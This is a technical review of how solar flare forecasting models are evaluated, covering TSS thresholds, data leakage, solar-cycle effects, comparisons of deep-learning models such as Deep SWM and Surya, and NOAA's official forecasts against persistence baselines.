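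For a calibrated forecast, the threshold that gives the highest TSS is the base rate. Let P be the number of flares and N the number of quiet cases. An alarm for a region with flare probability x adds x/P to the expected hit rate and (1 − x)/N to the expected false alarm rate. The TSS gains if

$$\frac{x}{P} > \frac{1-x}{N}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad x > \frac{P}{P+N}$$

and the right-hand side is the base rate. In the invented test, a forecaster who wanted the highest TSS would warn whenever the chance of a flare exceeded 3 per cent.

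Kubo (2019), in *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?*, gives a general proof and checks it against ten published flare models. The fairly well-calibrated models had their highest true skill statistic (TSS) at thresholds within 0.05 of the base rate. For the four poorly calibrated models, the threshold with the highest TSS differed from the base rate by 0.15 to 0.39.

The converse is not true, because the TSS can peak at a threshold equal to the base rate even when the forecast probabilities are wrong. Suppose the base rate is 10 per cent and, when the model forecasts a flare with probability x, the true probability is √(0.1x). The TSS still peaks at a threshold of 10 per cent, but when the model forecasts a 90 per cent chance of a flare, one occurs only 30 per cent of the time.

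Nishizuka, Kubo and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares*, retrained Deep Flare Net to see what it would lose if its probabilities were calibrated. Training for the original network weighted errors on flares of at least M class 50 times as heavily as other errors, and the network's probabilities were far too high. The new version weighted all errors equally. Flares of at least M class followed 3.2 per cent of the cases.

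| Version | Highest TSS | Threshold at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, weighted | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Retrained, unweighted | 0.77 | 0.04 |

The retrained version had a Brier skill score of 0.30 and ranked regions by risk almost as well as the original. But it would look much worse if the two were compared at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

The threshold for counting a forecast as an alarm can change the scores of NOAA's one-day forecasts for M-class flares. When Camporeale and Berger counted only probabilities of at least 50 per cent as alarms, the forecasts caught 53 per cent of flare days, with a TSS of 0.44. At a threshold of 20 per cent, the forecasts caught 86 per cent and the TSS rose to 0.58, but precision fell from 62 to 44 per cent and the HSS from 0.47 to 0.43. Whether the lower threshold was an improvement therefore depends on the score used.

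Camporeale and Berger treat their best threshold of 20 per cent as a sign of poor calibration, because they expect a calibrated model's best threshold to be near 50 per cent. This conflicts with Kubo's proof. M-class flares occurred on 20.6 per cent of the days in their data, so by his result a calibrated forecast should have a best threshold of about 20 per cent, which also agrees with their reliability diagram.

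A high TSS can also come from a threshold that few users would accept. In *Toward Reliable Benchmarking of Solar Flare Forecasting Methods*, the best TSS for X-class flares required a probability threshold of 1 per cent. Using this threshold amounted to warning about every type of sunspot group that had ever produced an X-class flare, and most of the alarms were false. Researchers who choose the threshold using the test data instead of the validation data report a best-case score that forecasters could not have known how to achieve in advance.

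### Data leakage

A model can do well on a test by recognising active regions it saw in training, a problem known as data leakage. i4Ds compares this to training a network on ten million photographs of the same 100 cats. The network would learn the markings of those cats and be of little use on a new one.

Splitting samples at random into training and test sets can greatly inflate the TSS. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on magnetic measurements of active regions, taken an hour apart. The TSS averaged 0.92 when they split samples from one period at random, but 0.60 when they trained the classifier on one period and tested it on another. They attributed the difference to near-duplicate samples. Some of it may instead come from the solar cycle, since the level of activity also differed between the two periods, but a TSS above 0.9 after a random split is not reliable evidence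 of forecasting skill.

Zheng and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their network had a TSS of 0.762 on regions that also appeared in the training set and 0.734 on new ones. Based on the sample sizes alone, the standard error of that difference is about 0.017, so the difference could be due to chance. But the effect may be real, because the hit rate fell from 90.7 to 87.3 per cent on new regions while the false alarm rate barely changed. The hit rate depends only on the flare samples, and these included most of the near-duplicates because Zheng and colleagues had kept every flare sample but only one quiet sample per region per day.

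Keeping each region in a single set removes the main leak but leaves a smaller one. Sun, Bobra and colleagues point out that a flare in one region sometimes triggers a flare in a neighbouring region. If one of these regions is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model has indirect information about the test region's flares. Splitting by year avoids this, but solar activity may then differ between the training and test years. *Incorporating Polar Field Data for Improved Solar Flare Prediction* (2022) also tries a split by month, which it describes as closer to daily forecasting. A region visible at the end of a month can then end up in both sets. Pandey, Adeyeha and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Solar Flare Prediction using Deep Learning with Active Region Patches*, solve this by dividing the data into three-month blocks and assigning each region to a block by the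 date it first appeared.

Leaks can also come from routine data preparation. Researchers usually rescale each measurement to a common range. When Ahmadzadeh and colleagues took that range from the training and test periods together, the TSS averaged 0.60, compared with 0.27 when they rescaled each period by its own range. The first method uses the largest values from the test period, which a real forecaster would not have yet. The second avoids this but gives the same field strength a different value in each period. *Incorporating Polar Field Data for Improved Solar Flare Prediction* takes the scale from the training data and applies it to both sets, which a forecaster could also do.

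### The solar cycle

Even a test without data leakage measures accuracy only for the period it covers. If the base rate rises from 1 per cent in a quiet year to 6 per cent in an active one, the hypothetical forecast's precision rises from 7 to 34 per cent and its HSS from 0.12 to 0.43, even if its hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. In practice those rates change too. A model that keeps giving probabilities suited to quiet years will also underestimate the chance of a flare in active ones.

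Researchers can't easily correct for this in advance, because the base rate is itself hard to forecast. *SHAPE* (2026) describes a model that predicts the number of flares per year, trained on data up to December 2020. Over the next five years its average error was 204 flares a year, and the count for 2024 was above its 99.73 per cent range. An unusual number of large, complicated regions crossed the Sun's disk that year.

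Training on more than one solar cycle seems to help. Sun, Bobra and colleagues added data from an older satellite, which covered the stronger cycle before SDO's launch. Their sequence network had a significantly higher TSS when trained on both cycles than when trained on one.

### Leaving out regions near the Sun's edge

Pandey and colleagues included the regions near the edge of the Sun's disk, which many studies leave out. They reported scores for forecasts of flares of M class or stronger by distance from the central meridian, the line down the middle of the disk.

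| Regions included | TSS | HSS |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30° | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Within 60° | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Within 90° (whole disk) | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Only 60° to 90° | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The test set kept its natural class imbalance, so the HSS values are meaningful too. Leaving out everything beyond 60° raises the TSS by only 0.03, which is too little to explain large differences between papers.

The more serious effect is on coverage, because flares from excluded regions count as neither hits nor misses even though their radiation still reaches Earth. If flares were spread evenly over the visible longitudes, a model that caught 80 per cent of those within 60° of the central meridian and issued no forecasts beyond it would catch 53 per cent of all flares on the visible disk.

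### Removing weak flares from the test

Some studies also leave out regions whose strongest flare is C-class, which are the hardest to distinguish from regions that produce stronger flares. Sun, Bobra and colleagues compared regions about to produce an M-class or X-class flare with regions that had no flares in the day before or the day after the forecast. In their SDO data, 104,718 samples had no M-class or X-class flare in the following 24 hours. They excluded 26,977 of these because weaker flares followed, and another 11,392 because the region had flared in the previous day but did not flare in the next.

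Suppose 250 of the 970 quiet cases in the invented test produced weaker flares, about the same proportion as in that data, and accounted for 70 of the 97 false alarms. Discarding them leaves 27 false alarms in 720 quiet cases, which raises the TSS from 0.70 to 0.76 and precision from 20 to 47 per cent. Discarding quiet cases at random would have left the TSS about the same, but it rises here because the forecast gets these cases wrong most often.

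Sun, Bobra and colleagues give three reasons for the exclusion: it sharpens the contrast the network has to learn, it avoids the arbitrary border between C9.9 and M1.0, and the records of weak flares are incomplete. The records are certainly incomplete for B-class flares. Weaker flares should be more common, but Wang and colleagues found far fewer B-class than C-class flares on record, because the glow of an active Sun hides the weaker ones. If a model forecasts flares of any size, these gaps make some of its correct forecasts look like false alarms. Roy and colleagues leave the weakest flares out of their labels for the same reason.

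Incomplete records of weak flares don't justify removing regions that produce only weak flares from a test of M-class forecasts. If a B-class flare goes unrecorded, the region is still correctly counted as having had no M-class flare. A forecaster on duty also can't exclude these regions, because nobody knows until the day is over whether a region's flares will stay below M class.

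## How comparable models have performed

Published TSS values for forecasting flares of at least M class within 24 hours range from almost 0 to more than 0.8. Some models use a few magnetic measurements of one region, while others use a magnetogram, ten-channel images of the whole Sun, or only the Sun's X-ray brightness. Researchers also test on different years and choose their quiet cases differently, so scores from different papers are seldom directly comparable. The most informative results come from studies that ran several models on the same data.

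### The first transformers

The Flare Transformer (2022) used attention to relate successive magnetograms to one another and to a set of physical sunspot measurements that researchers had chosen in advance. Nagashima and Sugiura list its TSS as 0.53 ± 0.11 on data from 2014 to 2017. Without the measurements, the TSS was 0.20 ± 0.37, which is hard to distinguish from no skill. Most of the model's reliable skill seems to have come from the measurements rather than the images.

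SolarFlareNet (2023) used nine magnetic measurements of a region, taken every 12 minutes for 108 minutes, instead of images. These passed through convolutional layers, a recurrent network (an older type that reads a sequence step by step) and a transformer. Its TSS was 0.84 ± 0.03, one of the highest on record for this kind of input. But Riggi and colleagues point out that its developers counted the 24 hours from the start of each input sequence rather than its end. A flare in the first 108 minutes therefore counted as a successful forecast, although it had already happened when the last measurement was taken. The overlap is only 7.5 per cent of the window, so it probably explains at most a small part of the high score.

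### Magnetograms, videos and X-ray records

Riggi and colleagues adapted three pretrained transformers to forecast flares of at least M class. SigLIP2 takes one magnetogram of a region, and VideoMAE takes 16 magnetograms taken 72 minutes apart. Instead of images, Moirai2 takes the Sun's total X-ray flux for every minute of the past 24 hours, divided by the day's background level, and a record of which minutes had a flare in progress.

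| Model and input | Forecast for | Test cases | Share with a strong flare | TSS | HSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, one magnetogram | One region | 94,757 | 3.5% | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.04 |
| VideoMAE, 16 magnetograms | One region | 64,110 | 2.7% | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.21 ± 0.03 |
| Moirai2, X-ray record | Whole Sun | 4,150 | 16.8% | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 |

They conclude that the history of the corona's X-ray emission already reflects, statistically, the processes that cause flares. The comparison is not fair enough to show this, though it may be true.

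Most of the gap in HSS comes from the difference in base rates. The two scores and the base rate give a hit rate of about 81 per cent and a false alarm rate of about 7 per cent for Moirai2, and about 77 and 12 per cent for SigLIP2. If SigLIP2 had kept those rates but strong flares had followed 16.8 per cent of its magnetograms, matching Moirai2's base rate, its HSS would have been about 0.57 instead of 0.26. The gap would then have been about 0.12 instead of 0.43.

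The base rate can't explain the 0.09 gap in TSS, but the two models' tasks and data differ. Moirai2 doesn't have to predict which region will flare. Its data also cover about three decades, including several solar minimums with long runs of quiet days that are easy to forecast, while the magnetograms cover 2010 to 2018. Only Moirai2 receives a record of recent flares, and SigLIP2 might well do better with the same record.

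There may also be data leakage. The X-ray collection has 20,755 24-hour intervals, or almost 57 years of data, yet the record starts in 1995. Riggi and colleagues divided each GOES satellite's record separately, so many days must be in the collection at least twice, measured by different satellites. The share of each flare class is also the same in the training, validation and test sets to within a tenth of a percentage point, which a random split within each class would produce but a split by date almost certainly would not. If the split was random, the training set included many of the test days and their correct labels. A test that kept all intervals from the same year in one set would show how much of the 0.74 remains without this leakage.

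VideoMAE, which uses videos, did slightly worse than SigLIP2, though the difference is within the uncertainty. This is surprising, since a region's changes should help with forecasting. Riggi and colleagues tried to improve VideoMAE's result. Spacing the magnetograms 36 minutes apart gave a TSS of 0.57, and spacing them almost five hours apart, to cover about three days, gave 0.51. Retraining the whole network instead of its last layers gave 0.64. They suspect that VideoMAE's pretraining on about 300,000 ordinary videos transfers less well to the Sun than SigLIP2's pretraining on 10 billion images. Alatum and Nikolau's method of subtracting images may work better than leaving a network to find the changes itself.

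Riggi and colleagues also split the magnetograms anew five times, keeping all images of a region together. SigLIP2's average TSS stayed at 0.65, but the standard deviation rose from 0.03 to 0.17. The choice of test regions therefore affects the score far more than random variation between training runs does. Many papers report only the spread between training runs, and many of the improvements they claim are well below 0.17.

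### Deep SWM and the human forecasters

Nagashima and Sugiura built Deep SWM (Deep Space Weather Model) to forecast the strongest flare class on the whole Sun over the next 24 hours. It takes hourly images in ten channels, one from SDO's magnetic instrument and nine from its other camera. Most of the network consists of state space models, whose running summary x, called the state, follows two equations:

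$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx + Du$$

where u is the input, y is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. One branch of Deep SWM processes the last four hours in detail. Another processes a compressed summary of each of the last 672 hours, or 28 days, which is about one rotation of the Sun.

A separate network produces those summaries. It is trained to fill in hidden parts of solar images, a method called masked autoencoding. The standard version often hides a whole sunspot, which the network can't infer from the surrounding image. Nagashima and Sugiura therefore hid only 30 per cent of the patches in the most varied fifth of the image, where the sunspots usually are, and half of the patches elsewhere. The full model had a TSS of 0.54 with this method, compared with 0.40 when the standard version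 hid half of all patches.

FlareBench is a benchmark with 95,837 usable hourly samples from June 2011 to November 2022. The 
dataset covers a full solar cycle, but its test period, from December 2019 to November 2022, includes only the solar minimum and the rise that followed, with no maximum.

The table includes the Gandin–Murphy–Gerrity score (GMGS), which rates forecasts of several classes at once and gives the most credit for getting rare classes right. The CNN-LSTM combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one.

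| Forecaster | Test period | TSS | Brier skill score | GMGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SWM | Dec 2019 to Nov 2022 | 0.54 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.30 | 0.58 ± 0.03 |
| CNN-LSTM | Dec 2019 to Nov 2022 | 0.33 ± 0.31 | 0.27 ± 0.26 | 0.32 ± 0.17 |
| Flare Transformer | 2014 to 2017 | 0.53 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.97 | 0.50 ± 0.06 |
| Human forecasters | 2000 to 2015 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The evidence is too weak to support Nagashima and Sugiura's claim that Deep SWM's performance is superhuman. The human scores come from 16 years of daily work by Japanese forecasters, who had no SDO images for the first ten. None of those years overlaps with Deep SWM's test. Deep SWM's lead of 0.04 in TSS is also smaller than the variation in its score between test periods.

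The Brier skill scores are even less comparable, because much of Deep SWM's test period was quiet. Suppose the reference forecast is always 15 per cent, the long-run average, but flares follow only 2 per cent of cases in a quiet test year. Forecasting a zero chance every time would then give a Brier skill score of 0.45, well above those of both Deep SWM and the human forecasters.

The comparison between Deep SWM and the forecasters is not fair because they did not predict the same days. Deep SWM and the CNN-LSTM were tested on the same days, and Deep SWM's GMGS was higher by a statistically significant margin.

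The counts for the last of the three test periods show what kind of forecaster Deep SWM is:

| Strongest flare that occurred | Forecast: below C | Forecast: C | Forecast: M | Forecast: X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below C | 5,953 | 1,110 | 29 | 167 |
| C | 1,427 | 2,307 | 1,211 | 2,329 |
| M | 111 | 321 | 433 | 1,394 |
| X | 10 | 32 | 30 | 139 |

Deep SWM forecast an X-class flare 4,029 times and was right 139 times, or once in 29. It caught 66 per cent of the X-class cases. Nagashima and Sugiura say they deliberately accepted the false alarms because a missed X-class flare can do great harm. Forecasting X often also suits the GMGS, the score they used in training and to choose the final version. With the class shares in this table, forecasting X instead of C raises the score as much in one X-class case as it lowers it in about 40 C-class cases.

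If the M and X classes are merged into a single alarm, the same counts give a hit rate of 81 per cent, a false alarm rate of 26 per cent, a TSS of 0.55 and an HSS of 0.36. About a third of the alarms are correct.

### Surya and the 16 per cent

NASA and IBM released Surya, a foundation model, in August 2025. A foundation model first learns from a large amount of unlabelled data and then needs only light training for each task. *Surya* (Roy, Schmude and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 366 million parameters that takes in two sets of images of the whole Sun, an hour apart. Each set has 13 channels at SDO's full resolution of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. Eight channels come from the atmospheric camera, and the other five are maps of the surface magnetic field and gas motion.

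In pretraining, Surya learned to predict what all 13 channels would look like an hour later. Much of the change in an hour comes from the Sun's rotation. A network with 642 parameters that only learned to shift the pixels cut the error by 43 per cent compared with assuming no change. The team then trained Surya on up to five hourly steps in a row, feeding its predictions back in as inputs, which reduced its error at 12 hours by 17.8 per cent.

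An image of this size has 65,536 patches, so full attention would need 4.3 billion attention weights per head. Surya instead combines attention within small windows of the image with attention to a compressed summary of the whole disk.

To adapt Surya to flare forecasting, the team left its original weights alone and trained small additions to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here W₀ is one of the pretrained matrices, B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix with r = 8, this means training 20,480 numbers instead of 1.6 million, which is sensible when there are few flares to learn from.

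Surya was compared with two convolutional networks, AlexNet (2012) and the 50-layer ResNet50, on forecasting flares of at least M class within 24 hours.

| Model | TSS | HSS | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 0.436 | 0.522 | 0.561 |
| AlexNet | 0.358 | 0.398 | 0.454 |
| ResNet50 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.055 |

Surya beat the baselines on every score, but the baselines were weak. The ResNet50 had almost no skill in this comparison, while a ResNet50 in the SuryaBench paper, from many of the same researchers, had a TSS of 0.261. In that paper, Roy and colleagues also found that deeper ResNets did worse, perhaps because larger networks memorised the training data. It is unclear which threshold for a strong flare the SuryaBench scores use, because the main text gives M1.0 but the supplement gives 0.0001 watts per square metre, which is X1.0.

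A more widely quoted figure comes from Surya's launch, when NASA (2025) announced that the first results "surpass existing benchmarks by 16%". The preceding sentence in the announcement is about Surya's images of flares two hours ahead. Leese (2025), on another NASA page, combines the two claims, saying that Surya predicts flares two hours ahead with an accuracy 16 per cent above the benchmark. But in Engadget's *IBM and NASA made an open-source AI model for predicting solar weather*, IBM's Juan Bernabe-Moreno says the 16 per cent refers to predicting whether there will be a flare in the next 24 hours. IBM Research calls it an improvement in "solar flare classification accuracy", which fits his version.

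None of these accounts defines the measure behind the 16 per cent figure, and it doesn't match the published scores, in which Surya leads AlexNet by 22 per cent in TSS, 31 per cent in HSS and 24 per cent in F1. The measure can't be ordinary accuracy either. The three scores together imply that strong flares followed about 11 per cent of the test cases and that AlexNet was right about 90 per cent of the time, so an accuracy 16 per cent higher would be above 100 per cent. The figure may come from an earlier test or another baseline. The scores in the table are a better guide until someone explains it.

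In a separate test, Roy and colleagues started Surya shortly before a few known flares, and its predicted two-hour images brightened much as the real ones did. NASA captioned one example as a prediction of how a flare develops from its beginning phase, which is different from predicting that a flare will begin. These few chosen examples also can't show how often Surya would predict a flare that never came. The team describes its flare models as proofs of concept that are not ready for operational use.

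Surya's TSS of 0.44 is below Deep SWM's 0.54, but its HSS is much higher than the 0.36 from Deep SWM's last test period. Surya's scores imply that it caught about 46 per cent of the flares and raised false alarms in only 2 per cent of quiet cases, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms were right. Surya warns less often than Deep SWM, and a lower alarm threshold would probably raise its TSS. To show which model is better, they would have to be compared across all thresholds on the same days.

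### The models of 2026

The ResNet-Transformer that Cao and Zhao published in September 2026 forecasts whether a region will produce a C-, M- or X-class flare, or none. Its data cover January 2023 to September 2024 and include 442 C-class, 127 M-class and 9 X-class flares. That is surprisingly few for such an active period, since Wang and colleagues counted 194 M-class flares in 2014 alone. Cao and Zhao tested the model ten times on different groups of regions, with no region in both the training and test sets. For the 24-hour window, precision averaged 0.94, recall 0.90 and F1 score 0.91, with each class weighted by how common it is.

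These scores are for an easier problem than daily forecasting. The flare samples come from the hours before a flare, and the quiet samples come only from regions that never flared. The test therefore does not measure whether the model can distinguish the days when a region is about to flare from the same region's quiet days. The model could do well by recognising regions that flare at some point. The results for longer windows fit this explanation, because precision fell only from 0.94 at 24 hours to 0.92 at 72 hours.

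Cao and Zhao compared the ResNet-Transformer with a ResNet50 alone, which had a recall of 0.8307 and an F1 score of 0.7539. If a model always gives the same answer and is right for a fraction q of samples, its weighted recall is q and its weighted F1 is 2q²/(1 + q), which is 0.7539 when q is 0.8307. The match to four decimal places suggests that the ResNet50 labelled nearly every sample quiet, though it could be a coincidence. The ResNet-Transformer clearly learned more than that, but it is still unknown how much more it learned than a well-trained convolutional network would.

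No true skill statistic (TSS) was calculated because it applies to yes-or-no forecasts. Merging the M and X classes into one alarm, as Nagashima and Sugiura did, would have made a TSS possible, and that score would be much easier to compare with other work.

EVEREST, one of two other transformers from 2026, produces well-calibrated probabilities, which are useful to people who want to choose their own alarm threshold, though those who can tolerate few false alarms would have to accept a lower TSS. The other, the dual-branch model presented at the European Geosciences Union (EGU) meeting, combines a magnetogram with magnetic measurements through cross-attention. The Flare Transformer's performance collapsed without its measurements, which suggests that such a combination is worth trying. To show that the cross-attention itself helps, the dual-branch model's developers would need to compare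 it with a network that just concatenates the two sets of features.

### Whether attention brings the gain

The clearest evidence on whether attention improves forecasts comes from studies that add or remove it and keep the data the same. Yan and colleagues (2024) compared convolutional networks with and without three kinds of attention module, and also tested a pretrained Vision Transformer. According to Riggi and colleagues, the attention modules brought no statistically significant gain across the scores. The best network overall used a module that weights feature channels, and its TSS for flares of at least M class was 0.56 ± 0.10. With that much uncertainty, the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.05, though it is evidence against a large gain.

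X. Li and colleagues (2025), not the group that studied coronal mass ejections, found the opposite. They trained a video transformer on 24-hour sequences of 40 magnetograms, and it consistently outperformed convolutional networks. Its TSS was 0.74 ± 0.06 for sequences that showed one active region and 0.69 ± 0.05 when some showed several. This is the best evidence in favour of transformers, but attention may not explain the improvement, because transformers and convolutional networks usually also differ in size, pretraining and how they handle time. An earlier study from Pandey's group (2023) came closer to testing attention alone by adding it to a convolutional network for magnetograms of the whole Sun. The resulting TSS of 0.54 ± 0.03 was significantly higher than that of standard networks without attention.

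When Nagashima and Sugiura replaced the state space models in Deep SWM with attention, the TSS fell from 0.54 to 0.29, but the Brier skill score rose from 0.33 to 0.75. The version with attention may have given cautious probabilities, so that M or X was seldom the most likely class. In that case, a lower threshold might have recovered much of the lost TSS. Or it may have predicted quiet conditions most of the time, which Nagashima and Sugiura warn can score well in a quiet test period. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

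Surya's developers found that adding attention can worsen forecasts when flares are rare. The attention layer they added to turn the network's final features into a forecast had so many parameters that it memorised the training data.

Results from separate papers are weaker evidence, but they show no clear lead for transformers either. In Riggi and colleagues' survey, a plain convolutional network from 2018 has a TSS of 0.66 on magnetograms, about the same as the 0.65 for SigLIP2 seven years later. For magnetic measurements, the survey lists 0.68 for a recurrent network and 0.66 for a pure transformer. One of the highest scores for magnetogram sequences, 0.85 ± 0.07, came from a network that uses convolution for both space and time and also takes magnetic measurements as input.

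Attention probably helps in some designs, but the choice of test data affects scores much more. The case for attention is stronger where convolution has no obvious equivalent, such as in weighting ten channels differently for each image, but none of these studies tests that use separately. SDOBenchmark's test set is too small to reveal a gain of a few hundredths. If Alatum and Nikolau's network did beat earlier methods, its attention layers are only one of several possible reasons.

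### Which scores can be compared

Scores are TSS values unless the table names another measure.

| Scores | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 (0.65) and VideoMAE (0.60) | Yes | Both use the same magnetogram collection, but the difference is within the uncertainty |
| SigLIP2 (0.65) and Moirai2 (0.74) | No | One forecasts for a region and the other for the whole Sun, over different years |
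| Deep SWM (0.54) and CNN-LSTM (0.33) | Yes | Same data and test period |
| Deep SWM (0.54) and human forecasters (0.50) | No | No test years in common |
| Deep SWM (0.54) and Flare Transformer (0.53) | No | No test years in common |
| Surya (0.44) and AlexNet (0.36) | Yes | Same task and data, though AlexNet is a weak baseline |
| Surya (0.44) and Deep SWM (0.54) | Only roughly | Both cover the whole Sun, but Surya warns far less often |
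| SolarFlareNet (0.84) and SigLIP2 (0.65) | No | SolarFlareNet's input overlaps its forecast window |
| ResNet-Transformer (F1 0.91) and ResNet50 (F1 0.75) | Yes, with caution | Same regions, but the ResNet50 may have learned almost nothing |
| ResNet-Transformer (F1 0.91) and any TSS | No | Different measure, and no quiet days from regions that flare |
| Yan and colleagues' best network (0.56) and X. Li and colleagues' transformer (0.74) | No | Different inputs and data |
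| Alatum and Nikolau's network and any of the above | No | 24 Канал gives no score |

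## Whether the forecasts beat simple rules and work in daily use

A flare model can score well and still be no more useful than a simple rule that needs no computer. Forecasters use two such rules as baselines. Persistence predicts that tomorrow will be like today, so if an M-class flare occurs today, it forecasts another tomorrow. Climatology forecasts the long-run frequency every day, for instance a 20 per cent chance of an M-class flare.

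### Why persistence does well

A large active region can stay in view for almost two weeks and flare on many of those days. Suppose the Sun has one such region over a 20-day period, and it produces M-class flares on each of days 8 to 13. Persistence misses the flare on day 8 and raises a false alarm on day 14, but it is right on the other 18 days. Its TSS is 5/6 − 1/14 = 0.76, which would be a respectable score for a neural network. If the six flare days were scattered, each with quiet days on either side, persistence would miss all six and raise six false alarms, for a TSS of −0.43.

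Francisco, Berretti and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Solar Flare Forecasting Models and New Deep Learning Approach*, derive the general formula:

$$\text{TSS}_{\text{persistence}} = 1-\frac{\chi}{2\varphi(1-\varphi)}$$

where φ is the share of forecast windows with a flare, and χ is the share whose outcome differs from that of the window before. In the example, φ is 0.3 and χ is 0.1. If χ stays at 12 per cent while φ doubles from 6 to 12 per cent, the TSS of persistence rises from −0.06 to 0.43. The TSS is therefore independent of the base rate only if the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same, and for persistence they don't. A good score from an active period may owe a lot to the period.

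### Twenty-six years of official US forecasts

Camporeale and Berger compared NOAA's official forecasts with simple baselines on 9,828 days from 1998 to 2024. M-class flares occurred on 2,021 of those days and X-class flares on 254. NOAA's forecasters start from the past flare rates of each type of sunspot group. They then adjust the probabilities to account for recent flares and how each region is developing, and combine them into a forecast for the whole disk.

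Apart from persistence, the baselines use only the number of days since the last flare and the sunspot number. The study's "climatology" baseline is the frequency of flares on similar days in the past, so it uses more information than a long-run average. Naive Bayes and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, turn the same numbers into probabilities. A final baseline averages the others. Camporeale and Berger retrained the baselines every month using only earlier data, as a real forecasting service would have to.

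The table gives the scores for one-day forecasts, first with an alarm threshold of 50 per cent and then with the threshold that gives each method its highest TSS.

| Flares | Forecast | TSS at 50% | Best TSS | HSS at 50% | HSS at best-TSS threshold | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-class | Official | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| M-class | Persistence | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
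| M-class | Climatology | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| M-class | Average of baselines | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| X-class | Official | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| X-class | Persistence | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| X-class | Climatology | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| X-class | Average of baselines | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

Camporeale and Berger conclude that the official forecasts do not outperform the baselines, which is nearly right for M-class flares. The average of the baselines needs only a flare list and a sunspot count. It comes within 0.02 of the official forecast on every score in the table except the TSS at 50 per cent, where it scores 0.03 higher.

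The conclusion is too harsh for X-class flares. Persistence has more than twice the official forecast's TSS at a threshold of 50 per cent, but a sensible forecaster will rarely give a probability that high, because the chance of an X-class flare is only about 20 per cent even on the day after another one. The official forecast's hit rate and precision imply that it reached 50 per cent on only about 50 days in 26 years, while persistence raised about 250 alarms. With tuned thresholds, the official forecast has a TSS of 0.61, compared with 0.45 for the best baseline. It also has a larger area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

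Camporeale and Berger object that 93 per cent of the official alarms are false at the tuned threshold, and persistence has the better Heidke skill score (HSS). A fairer test would set the threshold so that the official forecast raises as many alarms as persistence, then compare their hits. This test could be run with the public data and code.

The official forecast also gives much better probabilities than persistence. For M-class flares, the official forecast has a Brier score of 0.11, while persistence scores 0.18, which is worse than the 0.16 from forecasting the average frequency every day. Camporeale and Berger discount the Brier score because it looks good when events are rare, but that affects all the methods alike when they forecast the same days.

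They call the X-class forecasts both overconfident and under-confident. The evidence for overconfidence is sound, because flares tend to occur less often than forecast when the forecast probability is above 20 per cent. The evidence for under-confidence is that the best probability threshold for predicting a flare is only 5 per cent, but Kubo proved that a low threshold is normal when X-class flares occur on only 2.6 per cent of days.

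NOAA does not seem to have published a reply. Its Space Weather Prediction Center had checked its own forecasts before, though. The center has a web page of verification reports, and its *X-class Flare Forecast Verification* covers forecasts from July 1986 to December 2013. Camporeale and Berger therefore overstate their case when they write that the skill of the center's forecasts "has never been comprehensively verified".

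The closest the field has come to a response was a panel in October 2025, which ESWW's *Topical Discussion Meeting report* (2025) summarises. KD Leka, who led a 2019 comparison of 19 operational methods, said that forecasts involving a human had done better in that comparison, and panellists from the Austrian and Dutch services also wanted to keep a forecaster involved. The Met Office similarly found that its forecasters' edited probabilities beat the raw model's (*Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre*). These results are good evidence that forecasters improve on automatic methods, but they don't show by how much forecasters beat persistence.

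Beating the official forecast is therefore a weak test of a new model, at least for M-class flares. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the official forecast has a TSS of 0.44, while predicting a repeat of yesterday's flares scores 0.46. A model needs to beat both, on the same days and over a range of thresholds.

### When activity starts or stops

Persistence always misses the first flare after a quiet spell, so a forecast that predicts this flare improves most on persistence. Camporeale and Berger tested the official X-class forecasts on days that followed more than 30 flare-free days. "Flare-free" must mean free of X-class flares only, because 7,058 days, or 72 per cent of the period, met the condition. Many of these days probably came during busy runs of M-class flares, although Camporeale and Berger describe the Sun as quiet for over a month.

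At the 5 per cent threshold, the official forecast caught 56 of the 66 X-class flare days in this group and raised false alarms on 1,257 of the 6,992 other days. Camporeale and Berger find this concerning, since a missed flare could kill an astronaut and about 96 per cent of the alarms were false. Yet persistence would have caught none of the 66, and the forecast's TSS was 0.67, better than its 0.61 for all days. Most of the false alarms are to be expected at such a low threshold, because an alarm means only that forecasters put the chance of a flare at 5 per cent or more, and a flare followed 4 per cent of the alarms.

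The official forecast did much worse at recognising the return to quiet. In the three days after each X-class flare day, it stayed below 5 per cent on only 38 of the 614 quiet days. This is partly due to the choice of threshold. X-class flares occurred on about 20 per cent of the days in this test, so a forecaster who correctly said 20 per cent every time would never have gone below 5 per cent. The test's 765 cases consist of exactly three for each of 255 flare days, so a day in the middle of an active run can count up to three times.

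Francisco and colleagues asked whether neural networks handle such changes better. They trained convolutional networks on images of the whole Sun from 2010 to 2019 and tested them on images from January 2020 to April 2023. Each network divides the disk into eight patches, estimates a flare probability for each and takes the highest as its forecast. One version uses magnetograms, and the other uses coronal images at 94, 193 and 211 Å.

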